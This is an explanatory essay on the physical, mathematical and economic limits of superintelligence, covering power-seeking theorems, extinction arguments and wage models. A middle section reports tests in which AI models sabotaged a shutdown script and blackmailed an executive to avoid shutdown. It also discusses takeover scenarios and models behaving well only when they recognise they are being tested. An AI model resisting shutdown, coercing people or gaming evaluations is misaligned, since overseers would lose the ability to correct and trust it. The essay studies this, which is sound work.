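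The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated that the same kilogram could store about 10³¹ bits if all of it turned into radiation. The Bekenstein bound is very loose for such an object, and only a black hole reaches it.

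The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large mind could work together. A radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. To a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, the wait would seem like 2 to 15 days. The parts of a superintelligence spread across the solar system could still cooperate, but they could not share each thought instantly.

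### Slower and colder computers

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can avoid most erasing. A circuit that works out "A and B" loses information, because an output of 0 is compatible with three of the four possible inputs. If the circuit also passes A and B through unchanged, it loses nothing. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can do any calculation without losing information. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is blank again. In principle, the calculation itself then requires no minimum amount of energy.

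Such a computer, called a reversible computer, still has to erase bits to correct its errors, and it has to overcome something like friction. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) gives the energy needed to push an operation forwards as inversely proportional to the time it takes, so a computer that works half as fast uses half as much energy to push each operation forwards. However, slower operation gives errors more time to occur. If each operation takes time t, the total energy it uses has the form a/t + b·t, where a and b depend on the machine, and this is lowest when t is √(a/b). The figure of 10⁴⁷ erasures a second therefore limits only how many bits a civilisation around the Sun could erase at room temperature, not how much it could compute.

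Erasing a bit also takes less energy at lower temperatures. A joule can erase ten times as many bits at 30 K as at 300 K. But colder surfaces radiate heat much more slowly, because the rate is proportional to the fourth power of temperature. A shell around the Sun that radiated all the Sun's power at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 30 K the radius would be a hundred times larger, nearly six times the distance to Neptune, and a signal would take two days to cross the shell.

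A civilisation could also wait for its surroundings to get colder. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 K and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that its temperature will level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as now. They suggested that old alien civilisations might be lying dormant until then, which would explain why we see no sign of them. This is called aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. They also found that errors stop becoming rarer below about 10⁻⁸ K, so the gain may be much smaller in practice. At that temperature, a joule is enough for about 300 million times as many erasures as at 3 K.

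Bennett and colleagues objected that such a civilisation would run out of negentropy, or order, rather than energy. Negentropy is the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. One bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. For example, a civilisation with a hot rock and a cold rock can run an engine on the temperature difference, use the engine to power its erasures and put the disorder into the cold rock. It can continue until the rocks reach the same temperature, and it gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. Waiting helps only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it.

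This objection seems right for the universe as it is now, which is full of matter far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues allow that their simple model may fail in a more realistic treatment of the distant future. Both groups accept the same law, and in both accounts a civilisation with finite resources can erase only a finite number of bits. They still reach very different conclusions about when it should use those resources, so applying a physical limit to the distant future also requires correctly identifying what is scarce.

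### How much of the universe is within reach

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues build on a 2013 study by Armstrong and Sandberg, who argued that a civilisation could use the resources of a single solar system to launch probes to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. The probes would have to copy themselves from the material they found. As exploratory engineering, the study shows what a civilisation could do if such probes are possible, whether or not anyone would want to send them.

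The table shows what travellers could reach at different speeds, with distances measured at the universe's present size.

| Speed of travel | Farthest distance, in billions of light years | Mass of stars within reach | Mass of all matter within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ kg | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ kg |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ kg | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ kg |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kg | 2.3 × 10⁵² kg |

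About 85 per cent of the total mass is dark matter, which settlers might not be able to use. The stars within reach at the highest speed still have, together, nearly 10²⁰ times the mass of the Sun.

No government or single mind could rule such a region forever. Over roughly the next hundred billion years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies that are not bound to each other by gravity so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Colonies might still follow rules that their founders had built into them.

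### Problems that no computer can solve

Some limits are mathematical and don't depend on energy or temperature. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

1. Suppose that a program H could always determine this.
2. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H answers that it would stop, D runs forever. If H answers that it would run forever, D stops.
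3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, then H has answered that it runs forever. If D runs forever, then H has answered that it stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

A superintelligence running on a computer could not have a general method for this either. It could still settle many particular cases, and engineers already avoid much of the difficulty by writing programs in restricted forms that are easy to check. Nielsen mentioned a similar result, that no program can classify all topological spaces, the abstract shapes that mathematicians study.

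Other problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing a huge circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method exists for ordinary or quantum computers. They have also proved that, in a version of chess for boards of any size, the time needed to work out perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

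Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. In a year, the data centre from the earlier example could solve problems up to about size 95. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is 5 × 10²⁹ times faster, would reach 193, and a billion of them working together would reach 223. Faster hardware therefore helps very little, and greater intelligence can't remove the difficulty if someone has proved that no quicker method exists.

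Such proofs cover fewer practical problems than people might expect. Computer scientists believe that many scheduling and design problems have no efficient exact solution, but nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP question). A superintelligence might find a fast method for some of these problems, or it could use good but imperfect answers. AlphaZero, for example, easily beats every human at chess without playing perfectly.

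### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because tiny errors grow very quickly. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research organisation AI Impacts, works through an example with three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are at least 5 centimetres. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly.

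Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike it at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

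If the distance between two balls' paths grows fivefold with each bounce, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Two balls that start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, the width of an atom, would then be 2.4 centimetres apart, so one could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely. Measuring a ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would let us predict its path for only about four more bounces.

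Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes better than atomic precision impossible. That overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second, quantum mechanics alone would allow about ten million times more precision, enough to predict about ten more bounces. But heat makes the atoms in the ball and the disks vibrate, which would probably spoil the prediction sooner. A limit of 22 bounces instead of 12 would make little difference to his argument, because no amount of intelligence could raise it much further.

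A superintelligence would therefore also have limits on what it could forecast. It might predict the weather somewhat further ahead than we can, but it could not predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon ten years from now. This limit is in addition to the one Popper argued for, that no predictor can foresee its own future discoveries. If the answer to a question about the later world depends on such details, nobody can know it in advance. The event horizon thesis, by contrast, concerns only what less intelligent minds cannot know.

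Chaos is a weaker obstacle to getting things done than to prediction. Heninger points out that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. Similarly, a reader of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, argued that a capable machine can choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. It can also correct errors as they arise. If a player could nudge the ball slightly after each bounce, she would only have to predict the next bounce, and could keep the ball among the disks as long as she liked.

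Some people have argued that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from being much more capable than humans. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the same reasoning would also rule out human planning, yet humans manage to carry out plans in a world full of chaotic systems. This reply is convincing, because humans outwit other animals without being able to forecast the weather a year ahead.

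Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its path, as AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains. Nobody can predict next July's weather in Madrid day by day, but the month will almost certainly be hotter than January. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) concludes that human behaviour is not chaotic in every respect, since we can predict some of it long in advance. It also concludes that both chaotic and non-chaotic processes occur in humans at every scale, from molecules to societies. If that is right, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict everything a particular person will do.

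### What the limits leave open

Most of these bounds lie so far above the capabilities of present machines that they rule out very few of the outcomes people ask about. Nobody can work out from Landauer's limit whether humans will survive, who will own the machines or what wages will be. The bounds don't rule out superintelligence either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, or 2.5 million times slower than light, so physics allows minds much faster than ours.

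The limits matter more when growth is fast. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts on average, so energy use could double about 44 times before it equalled the Sun's entire output. At 3 per cent growth a year, that would take about a thousand years. It would take less than four years if the economy doubled every month, as it might in the next of Hanson's growth modes, and energy use kept pace. Settlers could then move on to other stars, but the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Energy use therefore can't keep growing by a fixed percentage forever. Economic value might continue to grow for longer, because people can come to value things that take no more energy to make.

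All the physical limits also depend on current physics being right, at least in the conditions where people apply it. Turing's proof is safer because it is mathematics, but applying it to real machines means assuming that none can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Lloyd's figures are less secure because physicists still lack a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* estimates that gravity lowers his speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

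New physics can also remove a limit. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun could have been shining if its heat came from contraction under gravity. He thought it almost certain that the Sun had not lit the Earth for as long as 500 million years, unless it had an energy source nobody yet knew about. That source turned out to be nuclear fusion, and the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old.

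## Predicting behaviour from goals and competition

Physical laws limit what a superintelligence could do, but they aren't enough to predict what it would choose to do. People usually try to predict that from its goals. Knowing that the chess computer Deep Blue aims to win is enough to predict that it will win, but nobody yet knows what a superintelligence will try to achieve. Some writers therefore look for behaviour that would serve almost any goal, while others ask which agents would survive competition, whatever they wanted.

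### Means that serve almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, looked for such behaviour in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a machine's only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. It will probably play less chess if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent that too. More computers and electricity would help it play better, so it has a reason to get them. Omohundro expected these tendencies in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

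In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. These include surviving, keeping their goals, becoming smarter, improving their technology and gaining resources. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, but we can still predict a good deal of what it will do.

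### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the first formal theory of this tendency. It describes a machine's situation as a set of states, actions that lead from one to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

For example, suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off or stay on and move permanently to room A, B or C, and that only the final state matters. The four possible endings (off, A, B and C) can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways. Being off comes first in 6 of them. In the other 18, a room comes first, so the optimal choice is to stay on. With 99 rooms instead of three, staying on would be optimal for 99 per cent of the rankings.

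The proof relies on symmetry. For any set of rewards that makes being off the best ending, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for room A makes staying on optimal. The same works for rooms B and C, so for every set of rewards that favours being off, three others favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the definition, which amounts to

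Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5. Being on with a free choice of room has a power of 0.75, because the highest of three random numbers is larger on average than a single one.

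As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the theorem covers most reward functions in environments with the right symmetries. "Most" here is a count of possible goals, not the probability that a real machine will have one of them. A company that trains a machine to switch off on request isn't picking the machine's goal at random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. But Turner has also argued that trained systems don't generally try to maximise the reward used to train them, so his results may not apply to them directly.

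### How much follows from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that she is then somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more options later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

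A simple calculation shows how a small bias against leaving outcomes to chance can arise. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that she values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. It is her best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent each for A and B.

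Gallow and Turner therefore agree that random goals favour keeping options open. They disagree about whether this leads to anything as specific as seizing control from humans. Trying to take over the world would give Sia more choices if it worked, but it would also be a gamble, so one of Gallow's biases would favour the attempt and another would count against it. Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision.

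The weak point in Gallow's analysis is the random draw, which treats the value of each possible world as independent of the others. An agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips might therefore hate one with a billion and one. Real goals are rarely like that. If Sia values similar worlds similarly, and her goal is something she can always have more of, extra resources will help her much more often. Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who preferred another should say which. That is a fair demand, because "most goals favour seeking power" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to count goals.

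Developers won't choose goals at random. They train AI systems for work that takes time, money and electricity, which makes the systems more likely to have goals that resources would help them achieve. They also train the systems to obey instructions and accept correction, which makes resistance to shutdown less likely. A forecast about a real system should therefore depend mainly on what its training produces.

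An action can help with a goal without being worth doing. A machine that wants a cup of tea could make tea slightly more certain by seizing a power station, but simply boiling a kettle would be a better choice. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two leading kinds of account supports the conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a machine might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare it to a state that seeks power but doesn't wipe out every rival, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since states also hold back because conquest takes a lot of effort and resources, and a superintelligence might need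 little of either.

### Tests on current models

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down and kept working on their maths problems. The same year, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional office scenarios, and some of the models blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down.

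These results show that current models can behave as Omohundro expected, but it is less clear why they do. A model might disable the script because it prioritizes finishing the task over a vague instruction about shutdown, and clearer instructions made the sabotage much rarer in some models. It might also be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that resist being shut down. As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still treats it as an open question whether the leading models internally represent shutdown as having negative value.

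The tests would be weak evidence about superintelligence even if the explanation were clear. Researchers often design the scenarios so that the model has few ways to reach its goal without misbehaving, and developers may train later systems quite differently. Good behaviour is weak evidence too, because a more capable system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Bostrom's predictions of 1998

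Bostrom made two predictions in Hanson's 1998 discussion that go well beyond a list of useful means. The first is that a superintelligence would settle space in every direction. This assumes that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light is practical, that nobody stops the settlers, and that the superintelligence has a use for distant matter. A machine with the goal of keeping one garden tidy might not need distant matter, although it might still settle nearby stars to protect the garden.

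The absence of visible alien civilisations is some evidence about whether advanced civilisations expand. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that over cosmological periods we should expect somebody to colonise unused resources. If every advanced civilisation expanded, an older one that arose close enough should have reached us by now. Either advanced civilisations are very rare, or some of them don't expand in any way we can see. Vinge had suggested that they might be too strange for us to interact with, and Bostrom disagreed. Nobody can yet tell from this evidence which explanation is right.

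Expansion also needn't mean competing with humans for the Earth. Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1998 that humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

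Bostrom's other prediction was that the world will probably settle into one of a few stable states, or "attractors", depending on whose values become dominant. He called this the track hypothesis, because events that get onto one of these "tracks" continue to its end. It requires that the makers of the superintelligence succeed in giving it their values, that it keeps those values, and that no rival can stop it. The values must also call for as much of something as possible. Many people's values do not, because they want a good life for their family and have no view about what should happen to the matter in other galaxies.

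The assumption about the makers looks weaker now than it did in 1998. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce a machine with values nobody intended. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 introduction to extinction risk, argues that current methods normally produce this result. Developers reward a system's outward behaviour and have no reliable way to choose the goals that form inside it. If that is right, studying the makers would reveal little about the later world, and the number of possible tracks would be enormous.

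Philosophers also dispute whether a superintelligence would keep its values. Bostrom thought it would, because an agent that changes a goal is less likely to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. One way to see why is that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has any reason to pursue it, so it makes no mistake by failing to. But while the agent still has the goal, it can foresee that dropping it would make success less likely. Similarly, someone who wants to stay sober but expects to feel differently later may sensibly lock the drinks cabinet in advance.

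### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) uses competition to predict how space settlers would behave, without needing to know their values. The settlers send small craft, which he calls seeds, to "oases" such as stars. A seed that arrives safely builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. The first settlers may want many different things, but those who linger or travel slowly fall behind. After enough generations, the front of the wave of settlement contains only the descendants of those who used the fastest strategies.

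The model gives definite results. Suppose each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony founds N/A new ones on average. If x is the distance between a colony and its successor, and T is the time between their foundings, the front advances at speed x/T. The winning strategy makes x/T as large as possible while keeping N/A at 1 or more, because below 1 the line dies out. At the front, N/A is exactly 1, because a colony with two surviving seeds on average could launch its seeds earlier or send them further, lose one of the two, and pull ahead.

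Hanson also concludes that the settlers would devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey. Halving the danger over each stretch of the route raises the odds to one in a million, because the new survival probability is the square root of the old one. A million tougher seeds would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

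Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, applied the model to our descendants a million years from now. He expects those at the front to live without luxuries and to use up each oasis with little concern for what they leave behind. He doesn't try to predict their art or languages, and finds it hard to say much about their minds. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

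Hal Finney, who had compared humans among posthumans to insects among people, thought Hanson's reasoning might offer one of the simple conclusions we can still draw. The argument from selection is appealing because it doesn't depend on how clever the settlers are or what they think about, since slow settlers arrive late however intelligent they are.

The number of generations matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so selection has many generations to work on. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, the whole process may take only a few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can make a fast and reliable journey of a million light years, so his conclusion about behaviour depends partly on an engineering question that nobody can answer yet.

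Hanson also assumes that settlers differ in their values and act independently, that whoever reaches an oasis first can keep it, and that technology has stopped improving. Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument applies mainly to the front of the wave. A civilisation that cares about happy lives could race for territory first and fill it with happy people later. Hanson thinks few colonists would stay far behind the front if competition had been intense, because selection would have favoured those who tried to catch up.

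### If one agent dominates

Selection operates only where there are competitors. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers a world in which unconscious but efficient agents outcompete those who still enjoy music, friendship and leisure. A country could tax the efficient agents to support the others, but it would then grow more slowly than countries that didn't, so selection would reappear between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process. A singleton is a world order that has no outside competitors and can prevent challenges from within, such as a democratic world government or a single very powerful machine.

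Hanson accepts that such control would defeat his argument. He writes that expansion would be slow if a strong central government made sure for a million years that every settler wanted it to be slow. He thinks the outcome depends on a limited period when the region around Earth is still growing quickly, and richer, more advanced expeditions can overtake any rebels. Once growth slows, rebels with a long enough lead can never be caught, because nothing can travel faster than light. Bostrom proposes that the singleton delay large-scale settlement until it can build settlers that reliably obey its basic laws and pass that obedience on to their descendants.

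If one agent takes control early and can keep its own settlers loyal, a forecaster can learn very little from selection about what happens next and has to go back to that agent's values. The track hypothesis suits this case. If many independent agents spread out, their original values matter less and the pressure to compete matters more, which suits Hanson's model. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several competing agents, but this was a guess, so a forecaster has to give some probability to each case.

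Less efficient agents might also survive competition better than the comparison with plants and animals suggests. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents can form alliances, and that advanced ones might be able to make permanent, verifiable commitments. Some of the music lovers could then join the winning side in a conflict and receive guaranteed protection afterwards.

### Easy calls and hard calls

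Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reason from goals to predict whether humans would survive a superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On a page of the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy calls from hard calls and class the arrival date as a hard call. A date depends on when particular discoveries happen, and even the first person to see that a technology is possible doesn't know when they will. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government that atomic bombs might be possible, but he could not have told it that the first test was six years away.

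They treat extinction as an easy call because they think many different courses of events lead to it. The argument in their book and in *The Problem* runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that can complete long, difficult tasks must keep steering towards a result when things go wrong, so a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently.
2. Current training can't reliably give it the goals its developers want. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they ended up craving ice cream.
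3. For almost any goal, people are obstacles if they can switch the machine off, change its goal or use resources it needs.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, by means that nobody can specify in advance.

It is possible to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as when a chess player expects to lose to Deep Blue. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively soon.

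Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody knows how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a hostile system would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. On goals, he points out that AI training, unlike evolution, has engineers who can pause it, run tests and make changes. AI systems might also help researchers work out how to give AI the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system clever enough to work this out would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is useful enough to help and safe enough to use.

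On takeover, he argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could improve their security and use cheaper AI models to watch for plotting, and billions of other capable AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to cooperate with one another and exclude humans. This cooperation would require most of them to have the wrong goals too, so this reply depends on the answer to Kraus's question about goals.

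They also argue that tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter, because the first system able to kill everyone will be in a situation that no earlier system faced. Kraus says they don't explain why the change from harmless to deadly should be so abrupt. If the change is gradual, developers could learn from failures that people survive, though they would have much less time to do so if AI research accelerates sharply.

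Szilard's warning had stronger evidence behind it than the prediction of extinction does. Experiments in early 1939 had shown that splitting a uranium atom releases more than one neutron, which a chain reaction needs. Nobody has a comparable measurement of what goals a superintelligence would have. The theorems about power-seeking don't replace such a measurement, since they show at most that keeping options open is useful for many goals.

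A conclusion that depends on several claims is very likely only if each claim is very likely. If steps 2, 3 and 4 were independent and step 1 were certain, each would need a probability of nearly 97 per cent for the whole argument to have a probability of 90 per cent. The steps are probably not independent, and MIRI could reply that survival also requires several things to go right. But the calculation shows how little doubt the "easy call" allows about each step.

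Kraus doesn't think this uncertainty should comfort anyone, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. His question about what happens first also leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence with methods like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares hope nobody will, and propose an international treaty to stop the research.

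## Economic models of a fully automated world

Economists who write about life after a takeoff usually assume that humans survive. They also assume some technology, such as machines that can do every job, and work out what would happen to wages and wealth. These conditional forecasts require assumptions about what the machines can do and what they cost, but not about how they think or when they will arrive.

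### A ceiling on wages

If an employer can rent hardware for $2 an hour that does a job as well as a worker does, she has no reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour to do it. If the rent halves every two years, the most she will pay falls to $1 after two years and to about 6 cents after ten.

An hourly wage of 6 cents may still buy as much as $2 did ten years earlier. If machines make everything people buy, and computing is the only cost, then prices fall as fast as the rent on the hardware, and something that cost $2 at the start costs 6 cents ten years later.

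The worker may be unable to afford something she needs if her wage falls and its price does not. Suppose the land under her room costs $10 a night. At $2 an hour, she works five hours to pay for a night, but at 6 cents an hour, she has to work about 167. Epoch AI calls this a straightforward case for thinking AI could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. The argument applies if production depends on things, such as land, that nobody can quickly make more of.

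### When a worker's value is the computing she saves

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, has worked out where wages would settle. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that engineers learn to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, which includes controlling robots. He also assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

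X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing used for that work, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour.

Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes ever more valuable. Producing energy and advancing science are probable examples. Work is "supplementary" if growth can continue without more of it, as may be true of crafts or hospitality. The argument then runs as follows:

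1. If only people did some bottleneck job, the amount done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Its value would rise until it was worth using computers for it. Computers therefore end up doing every bottleneck job, though people may work alongside them.
2. A worker in such a job now adds exactly as much as α units of computing would, so competing employers pay her the value of that computing.
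3. Supplementary work that people still do alone pays less than the computing needed to replace them. If it paid more, employers would automate it.
4. Computing keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, so wages level off while output continues to rise.

For example, suppose 100 workers can each do the work of one unit of computing, and the economy has 100 units. Workers produce half of the output and receive half of the income. When computing has grown to 9,900 units, output is fifty times larger. Each worker earns as much as before, but together they receive 1 per cent of the income. As computing grows further, labour's share of income approaches zero.

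Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall to 1 per cent. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If replacing a worker takes that much computing, the share would reach 1 per cent once computers had a hundred times the capacity of eight billion brains. Running them on chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule would take 400 to 40,000 times as much power as humanity now uses. Physics allows chips about 350,000 times as efficient, so the outcome is possible, but the model gives no date for it.

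Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. He notes that this argument fails if they also need scarce resources such as land, because they would have to outbid the automated economy for them. But he argues that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise. Someone who owns no land would receive none of those rents and could still be worse off. Even if total wages didn't fall, particular workers could lose a great deal.

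How people lose their jobs depends on whether automation is limited by a shortage of computers or of methods. If engineers know how to automate a task but computers are scarce, wages change gradually as computing gets cheaper. If computers are plentiful but nobody knows how to automate the task, wages can drop suddenly when somebody finds a method.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that chess is easier for computers than walking across a cluttered room. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work may need so much computing that people continue to do it and keep a positive share of income. But Restrepo's model already lets α, the computing needed to replace human work, differ between tasks. A high α delays automation, but only an infinite α or a limit on computing power would prevent it.

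### If some tasks stay beyond machines

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) leave open whether machines will ever be able to do every task. They divide all work into small tasks, rank these by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. The results depend on how many very complex tasks there are.

If task complexity has a limit, machines eventually become able to do every task, and wages collapse. If it has no limit, and the number of tasks falls slowly enough as complexity increases, people always have enough left to do. Their wages may then rise forever, because a growing number of machines depends on the few tasks that only people can do.

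Wages can fall long before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation frees workers from their old tasks, and new machines and buildings make workers more valuable in the tasks that remain. If automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for too few tasks, and they earn no more than the machines that could replace them. Wages can therefore rise with moderate automation and fall as it goes further.

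This collapse seems to contradict Restrepo's result that total wages don't fall. The results differ partly because he compares the automated economy with one in which skill is the only scarce resource. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model already depend on capital (machines, buildings and other things used to produce goods) to make their labour valuable. If they retreated to a zone without AI, they would have to match the rent that capital could earn in the automated economy. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more like the present world, so the collapse seems the more relevant warning.

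Nobody has measured how complex the most complex human tasks are, so economists can't use the model to predict which outcome to expect. For the near future, they can still compare scenarios based on different assumptions, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do for the period up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point.

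### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's incomes depend on how much capital they own. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra hammers, for example, are of little use without more people to use them, so when the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and the wages of people who could use them rose. Robots that work without people would remove this limit on inequality.

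The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans' wealth is mostly in houses, which don't contribute to building robots, and the coefficient for share ownership is probably well above 0.9. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

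How wealth inequality then changes depends on investment returns. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes an argument that AI will give everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and today's ranking by wealth will not change. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen, partly because the rich can invest in private companies that others can't. If one fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and another of the same size grows by 8 per cent, the first will be about six times as large after a century.

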